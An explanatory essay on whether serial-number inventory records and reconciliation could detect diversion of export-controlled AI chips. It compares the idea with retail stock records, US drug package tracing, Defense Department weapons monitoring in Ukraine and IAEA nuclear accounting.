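# Tracking AI chips with perpetual inventory records and serial-number reconciliation to detect diversion

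## How perpetual inventory works, and what diversion of AI chips is

In a perpetual inventory system, a firm updates its record whenever it receives, moves or sells goods, so the record always shows what should be on hand. From time to time, someone counts the goods and compares the count with the record. This comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, is how shops, factories and parts warehouses notice theft, damage and clerical errors.

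AI accelerators, commonly called chips, are the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States forbids exporting advanced chips without a licence to certain buyers and countries, especially China, but smugglers have taken large numbers there anyway. A chip is expensive, has a serial number, and passes through several firms on its way to a data centre. In principle, governments and manufacturers could track the world's chips the way a warehouse tracks its stock, by recording every unit, counting them, and investigating any that are not where the record places them. Whether this would reveal a chip sent to a forbidden buyer depends on features of the method that are easiest to see in an ordinary stockroom.

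### Keeping the record

Lumen Learning, a publisher of open course materials, teaches the method with a firm that sells sound systems. When a delivery arrives at such a firm, a clerk checks it against the purchase order and adds the units to the record. Someone shelves them and, if the firm has a locator system, enters the shelf as well. Moving units to another shelf or building changes the location in the record and leaves the total alone. A sale takes units off the record as they leave. The balance at any moment follows from

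opening stock + receipts − issues = closing book stock

Issues are the units that left with the firm's knowledge. Book stock is the quantity that should be on hand if nothing else has changed the stock.

In the Lumen Learning example, the books list 64 sound systems that cost $1,255.50 each. Suppose the month opened with 50 units, 30 arrived and 16 went to customers, so 50 + 30 − 16 = 64. A physical count finds only 63. Accountants call the missing unit shrinkage, whether it was stolen or destroyed. The firm then makes an adjusting entry that adds $1,255.50 to the cost of goods sold (a debit) and subtracts the same amount from inventory (a credit), and the next month opens with 63 units.

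A firm with periodic inventory would have missed the loss because it keeps no running balance. It records its purchases, counts what is left at the end of the period and calculates the cost of goods sold from those figures. The open textbook site SaskOER gives the formula as beginning inventory plus purchases minus ending inventory, which in units is 50 + 30 − 63 = 17. Customers bought only 16, but the missing unit is counted too because, as OpenStax's *Describe and Demonstrate the Basic Inventory Valuation Methods* explains, the cost of goods sold includes goods lost to theft and other causes. A perpetual record reveals the missing unit because the firm can compare its count with a running balance that does not depend on the count.

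OpenStax's *Compare and Contrast Perpetual versus Periodic Inventory Systems* points out that firms with perpetual records tend to count their stock less often, so the records can differ greatly from the actual stock before anyone notices. The accuracy of the running balance depends on the last count and the paperwork since.

The adjusting entry makes the books agree with the stock on the shelf, but it also hides the discrepancy. Lumen Learning advises firms to post significant shrinkage to a separate account so that managers can watch it. An export-control agency would have to go further. A firm can write off a missing sound system as a cost and close the matter, but the agency would have to keep a written-off chip's serial number open as an unsolved case, because the chip may be running in somebody else's data centre.

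### Counting

The *Executive Guide* (2002) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, is still a good description of how careful firms count inventory. It draws on a study of twelve sites at seven large companies, including Boeing, FedEx and 3M. All seven kept perpetual records.

Some sites shut the warehouse and counted everything at once, which is called a full or wall-to-wall count. Most preferred cycle counting, in which staff count part of the stock each day, week or month until they have covered all of it, while other work continues. Cycle counting needs a perpetual record because staff must compare each partial count with a current balance. It also lets a firm focus on the stock that accounts for the most money. One maker of electronic components ranked its work in process by value times turnover, then counted the top 10% four times a year, the next 20% three times, the next 30%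 twice and the rest once.

Goods in transit can cause false discrepancies under either approach. If a pallet leaves on Friday, the counters come on Saturday and the clerk records the shipment on Monday, the count shows a shortage that never happened. This is called a cut-off error, because the record and the count refer to different moments. One of the GAO sites avoided it by having its software put a hold on the items selected for the day's count. With few exceptions, staff neither removed nor added to those items until the counters had finished. Nobody can put a similar hold on all the chips being shipped around the world, so any record of chips will show some discrepancies caused by goods on trucks or in customs rather than by smuggling.

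In a blind count, the counter gets the item number, description and location but not the expected quantity, because a counter who knows it may write it down without counting. Ten of the twelve GAO sites used blind counts. At one 710,000-square-foot distribution centre, counters scanned the shelf and keyed in the quantity they found, with no way to look up the recorded balance. If the two differed, a different person recounted within eight hours, and if the gap was still above $400, staff counted every location that held the item on the next shift. The accounting firm KPM's *How Accurate Is Your Company's Perpetual Inventory System?* similarly says that counters should never be given the stock listing and should work in pairs to prevent fraudulent counts.

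Separation of duties guards against a dishonest insider. The person who holds the goods should not also keep the record or approve changes to it, because someone who does all three can take a unit, log it as damaged and approve the change. Of the eight GAO sites that used cycle counts, five employed counters who had no other warehouse work. The other three let warehouse staff count and used blind counts to compensate. The starting position is worse with chips, because the operator of a foreign data centre holds the chips, keeps the local record and lets the inspector in.

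Counters who start from the record and look for each item will find out what is missing, but they won't notice items that should not be there. Nine of the twelve sites therefore also selected items on the floor and traced them back to the record.

When a difference remains after a recount, someone searches the transaction history and shipping papers for the cause, and a manager approves the adjustment. Larger sums need a more senior manager's approval. Many differences are never investigated, however. Three of the eight cycle-count sites researched every difference, while others set a tolerance, as high as 5 per cent of the quantity at some sites, and corrected the books without research when a difference fell below it. That is sensible for spark plugs, but in a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 5 per cent tolerance would allow about 500 to go missing without an investigation.

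### Matching serial numbers

Counting units is enough when they are interchangeable and only the total matters. It fails when someone can replace a missing unit with something else. For example, if the record places eight chips, with serial numbers 1001 to 1008, in one server, an inspector who opens the server and counts eight can't tell from the count alone whether any have been replaced.

| Serial number | Place in the record | What the inspector finds | Mismatch |
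|---|---|---|---|
| 1001, 1002, 1003, 1006 | this server | one of each | none |
| 1004 | this server | two units with this number | duplicated |
| 1005, 1007, 1008 | this server | nothing | missing |
| 2317 | a different site | one unit | unexpected |
| 9999 | nowhere | one unit | never issued |

A serial-number check finds that three chips are missing and three other objects are in their slots, even though the total quantity matches the records. Whenever the totals match, each missing serial number is offset by a surplus item, so the count doesn't change.

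Some of these mismatches may have innocent explanations. A technician might have borrowed 2317 from another site to replace a dead chip and forgotten to log the swap. The second 1004 is harder to explain innocently if the manufacturer issues each number only once. Serial numbers also let an investigator look up chip 1005's purchase order, shipper and last known holder, which wouldn't be possible if the records showed only a shortage of three units.

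Collecting the extra information takes labour, because somebody has to read each label. Retailers have automated part of this work. OpenStax's *Calculate the Cost of Goods Sold and Ending Inventory* mentions the bar codes and radio tags that feed modern perpetual records. But an ordinary shop bar code is the same on every box of a product, and even a unique tag identifies an item only while the tag stays attached.

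### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia and other chip designers have foundries and packaging firms make their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are then sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE, which mount the chips in complete machines. Others buy through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors seldom deal with end customers and usually work through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. The chips end up in data centres, whose operators may use them or rent them out.

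Every handover is an issue in one firm's books and a receipt in the next firm's, but no one keeps a combined record. When Nvidia sells a chip, its perpetual inventory correctly drops it, and a reseller's books do the same a few months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, has the strongest interest of any US agency in the whole sequence. It has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these capture cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. BIS can therefore add up receipts, but it lacks most of the issues it would need to subtract to calculate current stock. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the think tank CNAS had already called the agency's lack of a reliable way to know where chips were supposed to be a primary enforcement problem.

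The companies in the GAO study had the same difficulty on a smaller scale with goods in outside warehouses. They counted those goods themselves, sent someone to watch the count, or accepted a written statement from the warehouse. A government tracking exported chips has this difficulty with practically the entire stock, because other parties hold the chips.

### What US export controls forbid

The Commerce Department first put controls on advanced chips as a class in October 2022, and tightened them a year later. Exporters need a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send such chips to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse these licences, but since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for certain chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause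 Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country in the same restricted group, even if the buyer takes delivery elsewhere.

The newest export control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in force since 19 November. It extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. It also covers chips for data centres in any country if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other restricted countries.

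Diversion means transferring a chip to a buyer or place, or putting it to a use, that its export authorisation does not allow. Smuggling chips into China is the clearest example. An unlicensed sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is also diversion, even though the chip never enters China. A violation may even occur without the chip being moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule covers a change of use after export, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale.

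### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gives the most detailed public estimate. It covers chips that physically entered China up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer and faster Nvidia B200 counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The number of physical chips matters more for keeping an inventory, and the median for that is 466,000.

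Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip must first leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving people at Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the total, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling.

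Estimates of total diversion depend heavily on the share assumed to have been detected. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of diverted computing power has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote in the same report gives 10 to 60). Its central figure relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is no better data on chips. For example, if 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were known for certain, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply 250,000 in all, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

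To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, and Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed most of them sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for buyers who import chips without going through a vendor.

The diversion side yields a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale side about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ranges this wide were likely to overlap anyway. Epoch AI itself notes that averaging them narrows the final interval. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a similar total of 452,000, but it started from an earlier CNAS estimate that also shaped Epoch AI's resale model, so it does not independently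 confirm the result. The order of magnitude and the growth still look sound. In 2023, CNAS's best guess for that year was hundreds of smuggled chips, perhaps the low thousands, while Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone is 169,000.

### When a diverted chip would show up

Some of the evidence for smuggling already comes from crude reconciliation. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Customs data have a similar gap: Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Both gaps suggest smuggling, but neither identifies individual chips,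 and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

A record by serial number should detect diversion better. The claim to be tested is that if someone keeps such a record and checks it against physical counts, a diverted chip will appear as a mismatch, either missing from its recorded location or present somewhere it should not be. This requires four conditions to hold.

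The records must be complete. If resellers do not log their sales, a smuggled chip will be missing from its recorded site, but so will every chip that was sold legally and not logged, so a mismatch no longer distinguishes smuggled chips from legal ones. Reconciliation also cannot detect the diversion of a chip that was never recorded.

Counts must be trustworthy. At the GAO sites, the concern was employees who might steal a few parts, but a holder who has sold thousands of chips to a smuggler has a strong reason to stage the whole inspection. US prosecutors allege that defendants in the Super Micro case did this with dummy servers.

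A chip's serial number must also be impossible to move to another object. If the number is on a sticker and someone moves the sticker to something else, the physical count will still match the records, even if the records are complete and the inspector is honest.

Inventory methods track where chips are, so they can detect only harms that require a chip to move. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet while every serial number stays in its recorded rack. When BIS announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it spoke of aligning protections on remote access with controls on physical shipment. The law can treat the two alike, but an inventory will show no mismatch when a chip serves a forbidden customer from its recorded location.

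## How accurate unit records are for shop goods, medicines, weapons and nuclear material

A serial-number record is of little use against smugglers if clerical errors cause most of its mismatches. Nobody yet keeps a combined record of the world's AI chips, so the best guide to how accurate one is likely to be is the accuracy of similar records for other goods. Shops, the American medicine trade, the US Defense Department and international nuclear inspectors all track units, and the accuracy of their records varies widely.

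### Shop goods

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) compared nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one American retailer with the stock on hand. It found that 65 per cent of the records were wrong, and about a fifth were off by six units or more. The retailer's computers used these same records to reorder stock automatically.

The 65 per cent is the share of records that were wrong. Each record covered one product line in one store, such as all the blue shirts of one size, and counted as wrong if it was off by even one unit. A record of 20 shirts is wrong if the shelf holds 19, even though 19 of the 20 are where they should be. The error rate per shirt could therefore be far lower than 65 per cent. A quantity can also be right by accident, if a theft and an unrecorded delivery cancel out. A chip record would have one line for each serial number, so the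 retail figure can't be used as either an upper or a lower limit on its error rate.

DeHoratius and Raman also found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 per cent of the variation in record accuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7 per cent. The remaining 71 per cent or so was among products of the same category in the same store, so the retailer could not have solved the problem by finding a few badly run shops. Stock audits were associated with fewer errors, while complex store environments and some features of how goods reached the stores were associated with more. Such factors explained over two-thirds of the variation between stores and between categories, but only about 20 per cent of all the variation, so knowing the type of shop and product helps only modestly in guessing which records are wrong. If errors in chip records are spread similarly,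 inspectors who visit only the sites that look risky will miss many of them.

A later European study gave similar results. According to RGIS, a company that sells stocktaking services, researchers examined about a million product lines in roughly 100 stores and found errors in around 60 per cent of them. Records that were too high overstated stock by 6.6 units on average, and those that were too low understated it by 6.0. The researchers had some stores count their stock and correct their records while others did not, and the corrections raised sales by 4 to 8 per cent. RGIS has a commercial interest in the sales figure, but the error rate is easier to believe because *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (2022) cites evidence of similar error rates at a variety of retailers.

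Counting corrects a record only for a while. In *Investigating the Effects of Daily Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Multichannel Retailing*, Kull, Barratt and colleagues (2013) built a simulation using daily data they collected from a retailer that served its shops and online customers from one distribution centre. They found that the error in a record can change every day, so a record that looks accurate during a cycle count may be well off soon afterwards. Firms usually assume that the error they find on the day of a count is typical of the days between counts. In the simulation, larger daily swings in the error left the retailer with both more stock and worse service. Kull and colleagues also warn that counters can introduce errors into records that were correct.

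Retailers can find some errors without counting stock. If the record shows five units but the shelf is empty, a worker sent to fetch one will notice, and the retailer can correct the record. Researchers call this a free inspection. It works only when the record is too high, because nobody looks for stock that the record does not show.

When a chip is diverted, the record still lists a chip that the holder no longer has. Warehouses find some errors of this kind in the ordinary course of business, when a worker goes to fetch an item and it is missing. Nobody on the exporter's side will go to fetch a chip from a foreign data centre, and a holder who sold one already knows why its slot is empty, so a chip inventory would have to rely on checks to find all the missing chips.

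### Medicines

Shops record most goods as quantities, without distinguishing between units of the same product, while American medicines have a record for each package. The 2013 Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires a unique identifier on most packages of prescription medicine so that firms can keep counterfeit and stolen drugs out of pharmacies. According to Freyr, a regulatory consultancy, the identifier consists of a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date in a two-dimensional barcode. The product code and serial number together identify a single package, and the lot number links it to its manufacturing batch, which is useful for recalls.

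Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must also send the buyer a two-part electronic file when they sell packages. The transaction information identifies the packages, the seller, the buyer and the date. In the transaction statement, the seller declares, among other things, that it is authorised to sell the packages and got them from an authorised firm. According to NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, the other main duties include verifying identifiers and answering regulators' requests for transaction information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, describes the arrangement as electronic, package-level tracing that is interoperable, meaning that one firm's software can read another's files.

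Suppose a manufacturer sells a bottle of medicine with serial number 5521 to a wholesaler, who sells it to a pharmacy. Each firm keeps its own record of the bottle, and there is no central registry. If the pharmacist becomes suspicious, she can ask the manufacturer whether it issued that number for that product. This check will catch a counterfeit with an invented number, but not one with a number copied from a genuine bottle, unless somebody notices that two bottles share it. To reconstruct the bottle's history, the FDA would have to ask each firm for its records.

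Congress gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic tracing, but ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* recounts that many firms still found the requirements hard to meet when they took effect on 27 November 2023. The FDA first gave the whole industry a year-long "stabilization period", then set separate deadlines of May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, and November 2025 for pharmacies with at least 26 full-time employees. Smaller pharmacies had until November 2026. In August 2026 the FDA extended their deadline to 27 November 2027, 14 years after Congress passed the Act.

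The trouble was largely with the data. The FDA said that firms needed time to reduce problems with the electronic files and that it wanted to avoid interrupting the supply of medicines. When a record has legal force, a faulty file can hold up a genuine package. The regulator must then either enforce the record or let the goods through, and the FDA repeatedly let them through. An agency that made chip sales depend on matching records would face the same choice whenever faulty records held up a delivery to a data centre.

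The latest extension is for the smallest firms. Under the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy qualifies if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. The agency is still surveying these pharmacies to assess whether they can meet the requirements. Chips also pass through small resellers late in the supply chain. An American pharmacy has a reason to comply because the authorities can take away its licence, but a US agency would find it much harder to penalise a reseller in Malaysia.

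The Act's history is better evidence of how long it takes to build a record of this kind than of how accurate the record becomes. A chip registry would cover far fewer units and start with only a few manufacturers, so it should not need 14 years. But it would still be incomplete until the last small firm joined.

### Weapons

The Defense Department already inventories some exported goods by serial number. American law requires the government to monitor how foreign recipients use the arms it supplies. For weapons that contain sensitive technology or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands, the department applies stricter rules, called enhanced end-use monitoring. In Ukraine these rules cover Javelin and Stinger missiles and their launchers, night-vision devices and a few other types. Officials must check every item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and once a year after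 that, and keep the results in a central database.

The database marks an item as "delinquent" if nobody has recorded a check on it in time, so a delinquent item may still be exactly where it should be.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) examined the records for Ukraine. On 2 June 2023, checks were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of weapons, or 59 per cent by value. The share by number was 60 per cent, down from 87 per cent four months earlier. The evaluators did not try to determine whether anyone had diverted weapons, so these figures measure only overdue checks.

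The war explains much of the backlog. Most American embassy staff left Kyiv in February 2022, and the US military command for Europe suspended the checks. By March 2023, one US official and three local employees were checking weapons at the supply hubs across the border. Ukraine's forces had ten barcode scanners, none of them at the front, where weapons often arrived within days of entering the country. Until December 2022, the department had no procedure for these inventories in a war zone.

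Other causes had little to do with the fighting. In March 2022 the US Army emailed the serial numbers of a batch of Stinger gripstocks, the reusable handles that fire the missile. The help desk that runs the database overlooked the email and did not enter the numbers until 14 months later. The evaluators sampled 174 items from late 2022 and early 2023 and found that staff had entered 144 of them in the database only after handing them over to Ukraine. One Air Force missile office had sent no serial numbers because its staff did not know they had to.

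The software also gave 73 of the 174 items the wrong date for their next check, a kind of error that GAO had pointed out in 2019. Elsewhere in the database, the evaluators found due dates in 1970 and 2043. The delinquency rate is therefore only approximate, because some items were marked late when they were not and others were late but not marked.

The worst gap was in the records of weapons that had left the stock. Ukraine reported how many missiles it had fired but not which ones, so American staff could not tell which records to close. Thousands of missiles that no longer existed stayed listed in the database as active and overdue. Reports of lost equipment gave serial numbers, but the five the evaluators reviewed, covering 44 night-vision devices, arrived on average 246 days after the loss. Ukraine had agreed to report losses within four days of learning of them. Like BIS with chips,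 the department had records of most receipts but few issues from stock.

Fired missiles account for only part of the backlog. The evaluators separately sampled 129 reusable launchers that had entered the database before the scanners came into use in October 2022. Most of these launchers should still have existed, but nobody had checked 121 of them. The launchers are a better guide to chips than the missiles are, because chips also stay in use for years and can be checked repeatedly.

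The acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy objected to several findings. He argued that the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with the rules, and that a completely accurate, up-to-date inventory was not feasible during a war. He may have been right on both points, but if so, the government's confidence came from something other than the inventory.

### How the overdue share fell

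The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that weapons worth about $200 million were overdue for checks by May 2024, down from $1 billion a year earlier, even though the total value of the weapons had grown to $2.61 billion. Checks were overdue for 12 per cent of the items.

The biggest change was that Ukraine's forces now sent an inventory by serial number every quarter. American staff reconciled these lists with the database in both directions and found items in the database that nobody had ever counted, and items in Ukraine that were not in the database. The military services also got better at sending serial numbers in advance. Of 141 sampled items that did not come through another country, staff entered 137 in the database within 45 days of their transfer to Ukraine.

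Part of the fall came from closing records. When Ukraine listed a missile as fired or a launcher as destroyed, American staff moved it to an inactive status and it was no longer overdue. That was correct if the report was honest, but in most cases nobody on the American side saw the missile fired. Ukraine had previously listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended that later appeared in its own inventory as on hand. Those were presumably wartime mistakes, but a dishonest holder could deliberately report a working chip as scrapped and sell it once its record was closed.

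Weapons that came through a third country remained a problem. Allies gave Ukraine American-made weapons from their own stocks, with the State Department's consent. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory data, and staff had entered another 50 only after Ukraine counted them or the paperwork turned up. The evaluators interviewed staff at 13 of the American military offices that deal with the donor countries. Staff at nine offices said they had no part in decisions about the transfers, and staff at only two said they consistently heard about the shipments.

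The database listed one batch of Stinger missiles under Ukraine after the State Department approved its transfer, but an American official in the donor country believed the missiles had never left. Somebody had evidently recorded the approval as a delivery. A registry built from export licences would contain the same error every time a customer cancelled an order.

More recent evidence is reassuring but limited. In the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which covers April to June, the US military command for Europe said the department had found no credible evidence that the weapons had been illicitly diverted or misused. Weapons captured or lost on the battlefield do not count as diverted. Ukraine attributed all its reported losses to combat, and American staff generally cannot go to the front to confirm this. An independent count that found no diversion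 would be stronger evidence.

Investigators found similar problems with records of American weapons in Israel as in Ukraine. Defense News (2025) reported that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel. The investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions, but the share was only 69 per cent before the war in Gaza, so the war cannot explain all of the missing records.

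### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most demanding form of inventory control, because its inspectors must consider that a government may be lying to them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify that none of it has gone into weapons.

Each country divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas. An area may be a reactor, a store or part of a processing plant, and its boundaries are chosen so that the operator can measure everything that crosses them. The operator keeps the books, the government sends reports based on them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the books and reports with what they find on site. The result is a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF, which a Department of Energy glossary defines as

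MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the ending physical inventory. The part in brackets is the book stock. For example, if a plant's book stock is 102 kg of plutonium and its ending physical inventory is 101.4 kg, the MUF is 0.6 kg.

Whether 0.6 kg is alarming depends on the type of plant. A plant that dissolves fuel or works with powder handles its material in bulk. Some of it sticks to pipes, and no instrument measures the rest perfectly, so a nonzero MUF is expected, according to the glossary. Inspectors have to determine whether the figure is larger than measurement error can explain.

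Nuclear inspectors judge the size of a loss against the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. In a big enough plant, ordinary measurement error can exceed these amounts. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the uncertainty is 1 per cent, the records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one had taken anything.

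Separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, are much easier to account for because inspectors can count them without weighing them. In areas that contain only items, MUF should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem that should be investigated, even if it is only an accounting mistake. Chips are also separate items, so an inspector who finds 9,997 chips where the record lists 10,000 cannot blame the difference on imprecise instruments.

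Counting items does not show whether they are genuine, so IAEA inspectors also read the identification numbers and take measurements on some of the fuel assemblies to check that they are not dummies. Spent fuel under water, for instance, gives off a faint blue glow that inspectors can see with a special viewing device.

Repeating all this work at every visit would be slow, so inspectors seal containers and doors after a count and install cameras where material could leave. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can largely rely on the earlier count. The seal has to be hard to copy as well as hard to open. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has a pattern of scratches on the inside, which staff photograph before use and check against the photograph when the seal returns to headquarters.

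### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In Iraq, accounting for declared nuclear material worked, but inspectors still missed a weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, its main research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel there and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and more of it at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya.

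The declared fuel was still accounted for. Iraq had built its secret programme with other uranium that was not in the books, at sites not on the inspectors' list, so comparing the books with stock could not reveal the uranium or the sites. The inspectors' routine task was to verify the declaration, and they had little power to look for what it left out.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with this. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit undeclared places and can take swabs there to look for traces of nuclear material.

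A chip inventory limited to declared data centres would miss a hidden one in much the same way. But while a country can mine its own uranium and supply a secret programme with material that has never appeared in a record, advanced American-designed chips come from a handful of factories. A record that began there would include each chip before a smuggler could get it. Inspectors might never find the hidden data centre, but its chips would be missing from their recorded locations. This works only if the record starts at the factory and someone checks the places from which chips could go missing. A record that starts with whatever a data centre chooses to declare has the weakness that Iraq exploited.

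### Which of these is closest to chips

| Goods | Who keeps the record | Who checks it | What loss is acceptable | Could the holder be the adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop goods | the retailer | its own staff or hired counters | as much as costs less than prevention | seldom; usually a single thief |
| Medicines | each firm, for the packages it handles | trading partners, and regulators on request | no set allowance | sometimes, if a firm deals in counterfeits |
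| US weapons abroad | the Defense Department | US officials, or the recipient in wartime | combat losses, but no diversion | possibly, though it usually wants more weapons |
| Nuclear material | the plant operator and its government | IAEA inspectors | measurement error for bulk material, none for items | yes, and inspectors plan for it |

The weapons inventory is the closest to what a chip inventory would have to be. In both cases, a government lets valuable goods with serial numbers go abroad on certain conditions. A foreign holder then has the goods and may pass them on, and a small office far away has to find out whether the conditions are still being met. The department's main problems in Ukraine (late entries, unreported departures and transfers through third parties) would probably all recur with chips.

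Chips would be easier to check in some respects, because data centres are not usually under fire and a chip installed in a rack tends to stay there for years. But there are more chips to track. At $30,000 each, 87,000 chips would match the $2.61 billion value of the monitored weapons in Ukraine, and Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that. A backlog on the scale of May 2024 would also give smugglers many opportunities to divert chips unnoticed. If a million chips were on record and 12 per cent of the checks were overdue, nobody would have recently confirmed the location of 120,000 chips.

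Ukraine had a motive to report honestly that a chip smuggler's supplier lacks. It wanted to keep its weapons and needed the United States to send more, and its own reports did much to shrink the backlog. A reseller who has sold chips to a smuggler has good reason to submit a list that shows no chips missing. The people running a chip inventory could use holders' lists to decide where to look, but they would need the IAEA's methods for the checks themselves: inspectors who do not work for the holder, tests for dummies, and seals that the holder cannot replace.

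## Building the record: identifying each chip and logging each transfer

Whoever designs a chip record has to decide which serial number to follow before anyone can log a transfer. A buyer may receive a single card, a server with eight chips or a whole rack, each with its own serial number. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem with fuel assemblies. They can get an exact count because everyone agrees on what one assembly is.

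### What gets a serial number

The smallest unit is the processor package, which holds the silicon and its memory on a common base. A factory mounts the package on a board, which may be a card that plugs into an ordinary server or a module that sits on a larger baseboard, often beside seven others. The baseboard goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack.

The serial number that customers see belongs to the board. Nvidia warns in the manual for nvidia-smi, its chip-monitoring program, that several processors on one board may share a serial number. A record that treated each board number as one chip would therefore count some pairs of chips as one. The manual also lists two identifiers for each processor, a long code called the UUID and a 64-bit number called the per-device identifier. The record should include at least one of them alongside the board's serial number.

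Recording only servers takes less work than recording every chip, with 125,000 lines instead of a million for a million chips in eight-chip servers, but it can miss the diversion of individual chips. If an operator sells two working chips from a server and fits two dead ones in their place, the server is still in its rack with its label on, so a count of servers finds nothing wrong. A rack-level record has the same weakness on a larger scale.

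Parent-child links between serial numbers solve this. Each chip's entry lists the server that contains it (its parent), and each server's entry lists its rack. When a reseller ships the server, one entry records the transfer of the server and all eight chips. When a technician removes a chip, she ends its link to the server and records where it went.

Software can collect many of these links. On systems that support it, nvidia-smi lists the serial number of the chassis around each chip, along with the chip's slot, tray and position. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding serial numbers shows a server's management software returning separate records for the baseboard and for a chip module on it, but the sample output gives both the same serial number. That number is presumably a placeholder, but a registry should reject a real submission with the same duplication, because the serial number wouldn't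 distinguish the module from the baseboard.

Linking chips to their server in the record saves labour, but a clerk who scans the server's label confirms only the server and assumes that its eight chips are inside. The record should therefore give both the date of each chip's last entry and the date when somebody last checked the chip itself.

### Printed labels, software and device keys

A checker can identify a chip by its label, by a serial number that software reads, or by a secret cryptographic key built into the silicon (a device key).

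| Identifier | What a match proves | Cost | Works on a boxed, unpowered chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | a label with this number is here | a scanner, plus the labour of opening servers | yes, once someone opens the box |
| Serial number read by software | the server reported this number | very little per chip | no |
| Device key | the chip with this key is switched on and reachable | compatible equipment, setup and sometimes a reset | no |

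According to Nvidia's guide, every Nvidia chip has a visible label with its serial number and a bar code. The label is the only one of the three identifiers that a customs officer or warehouse clerk can use, but it is the easiest to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers relabel diverted chips before shipping them to China, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that labels were transferred.

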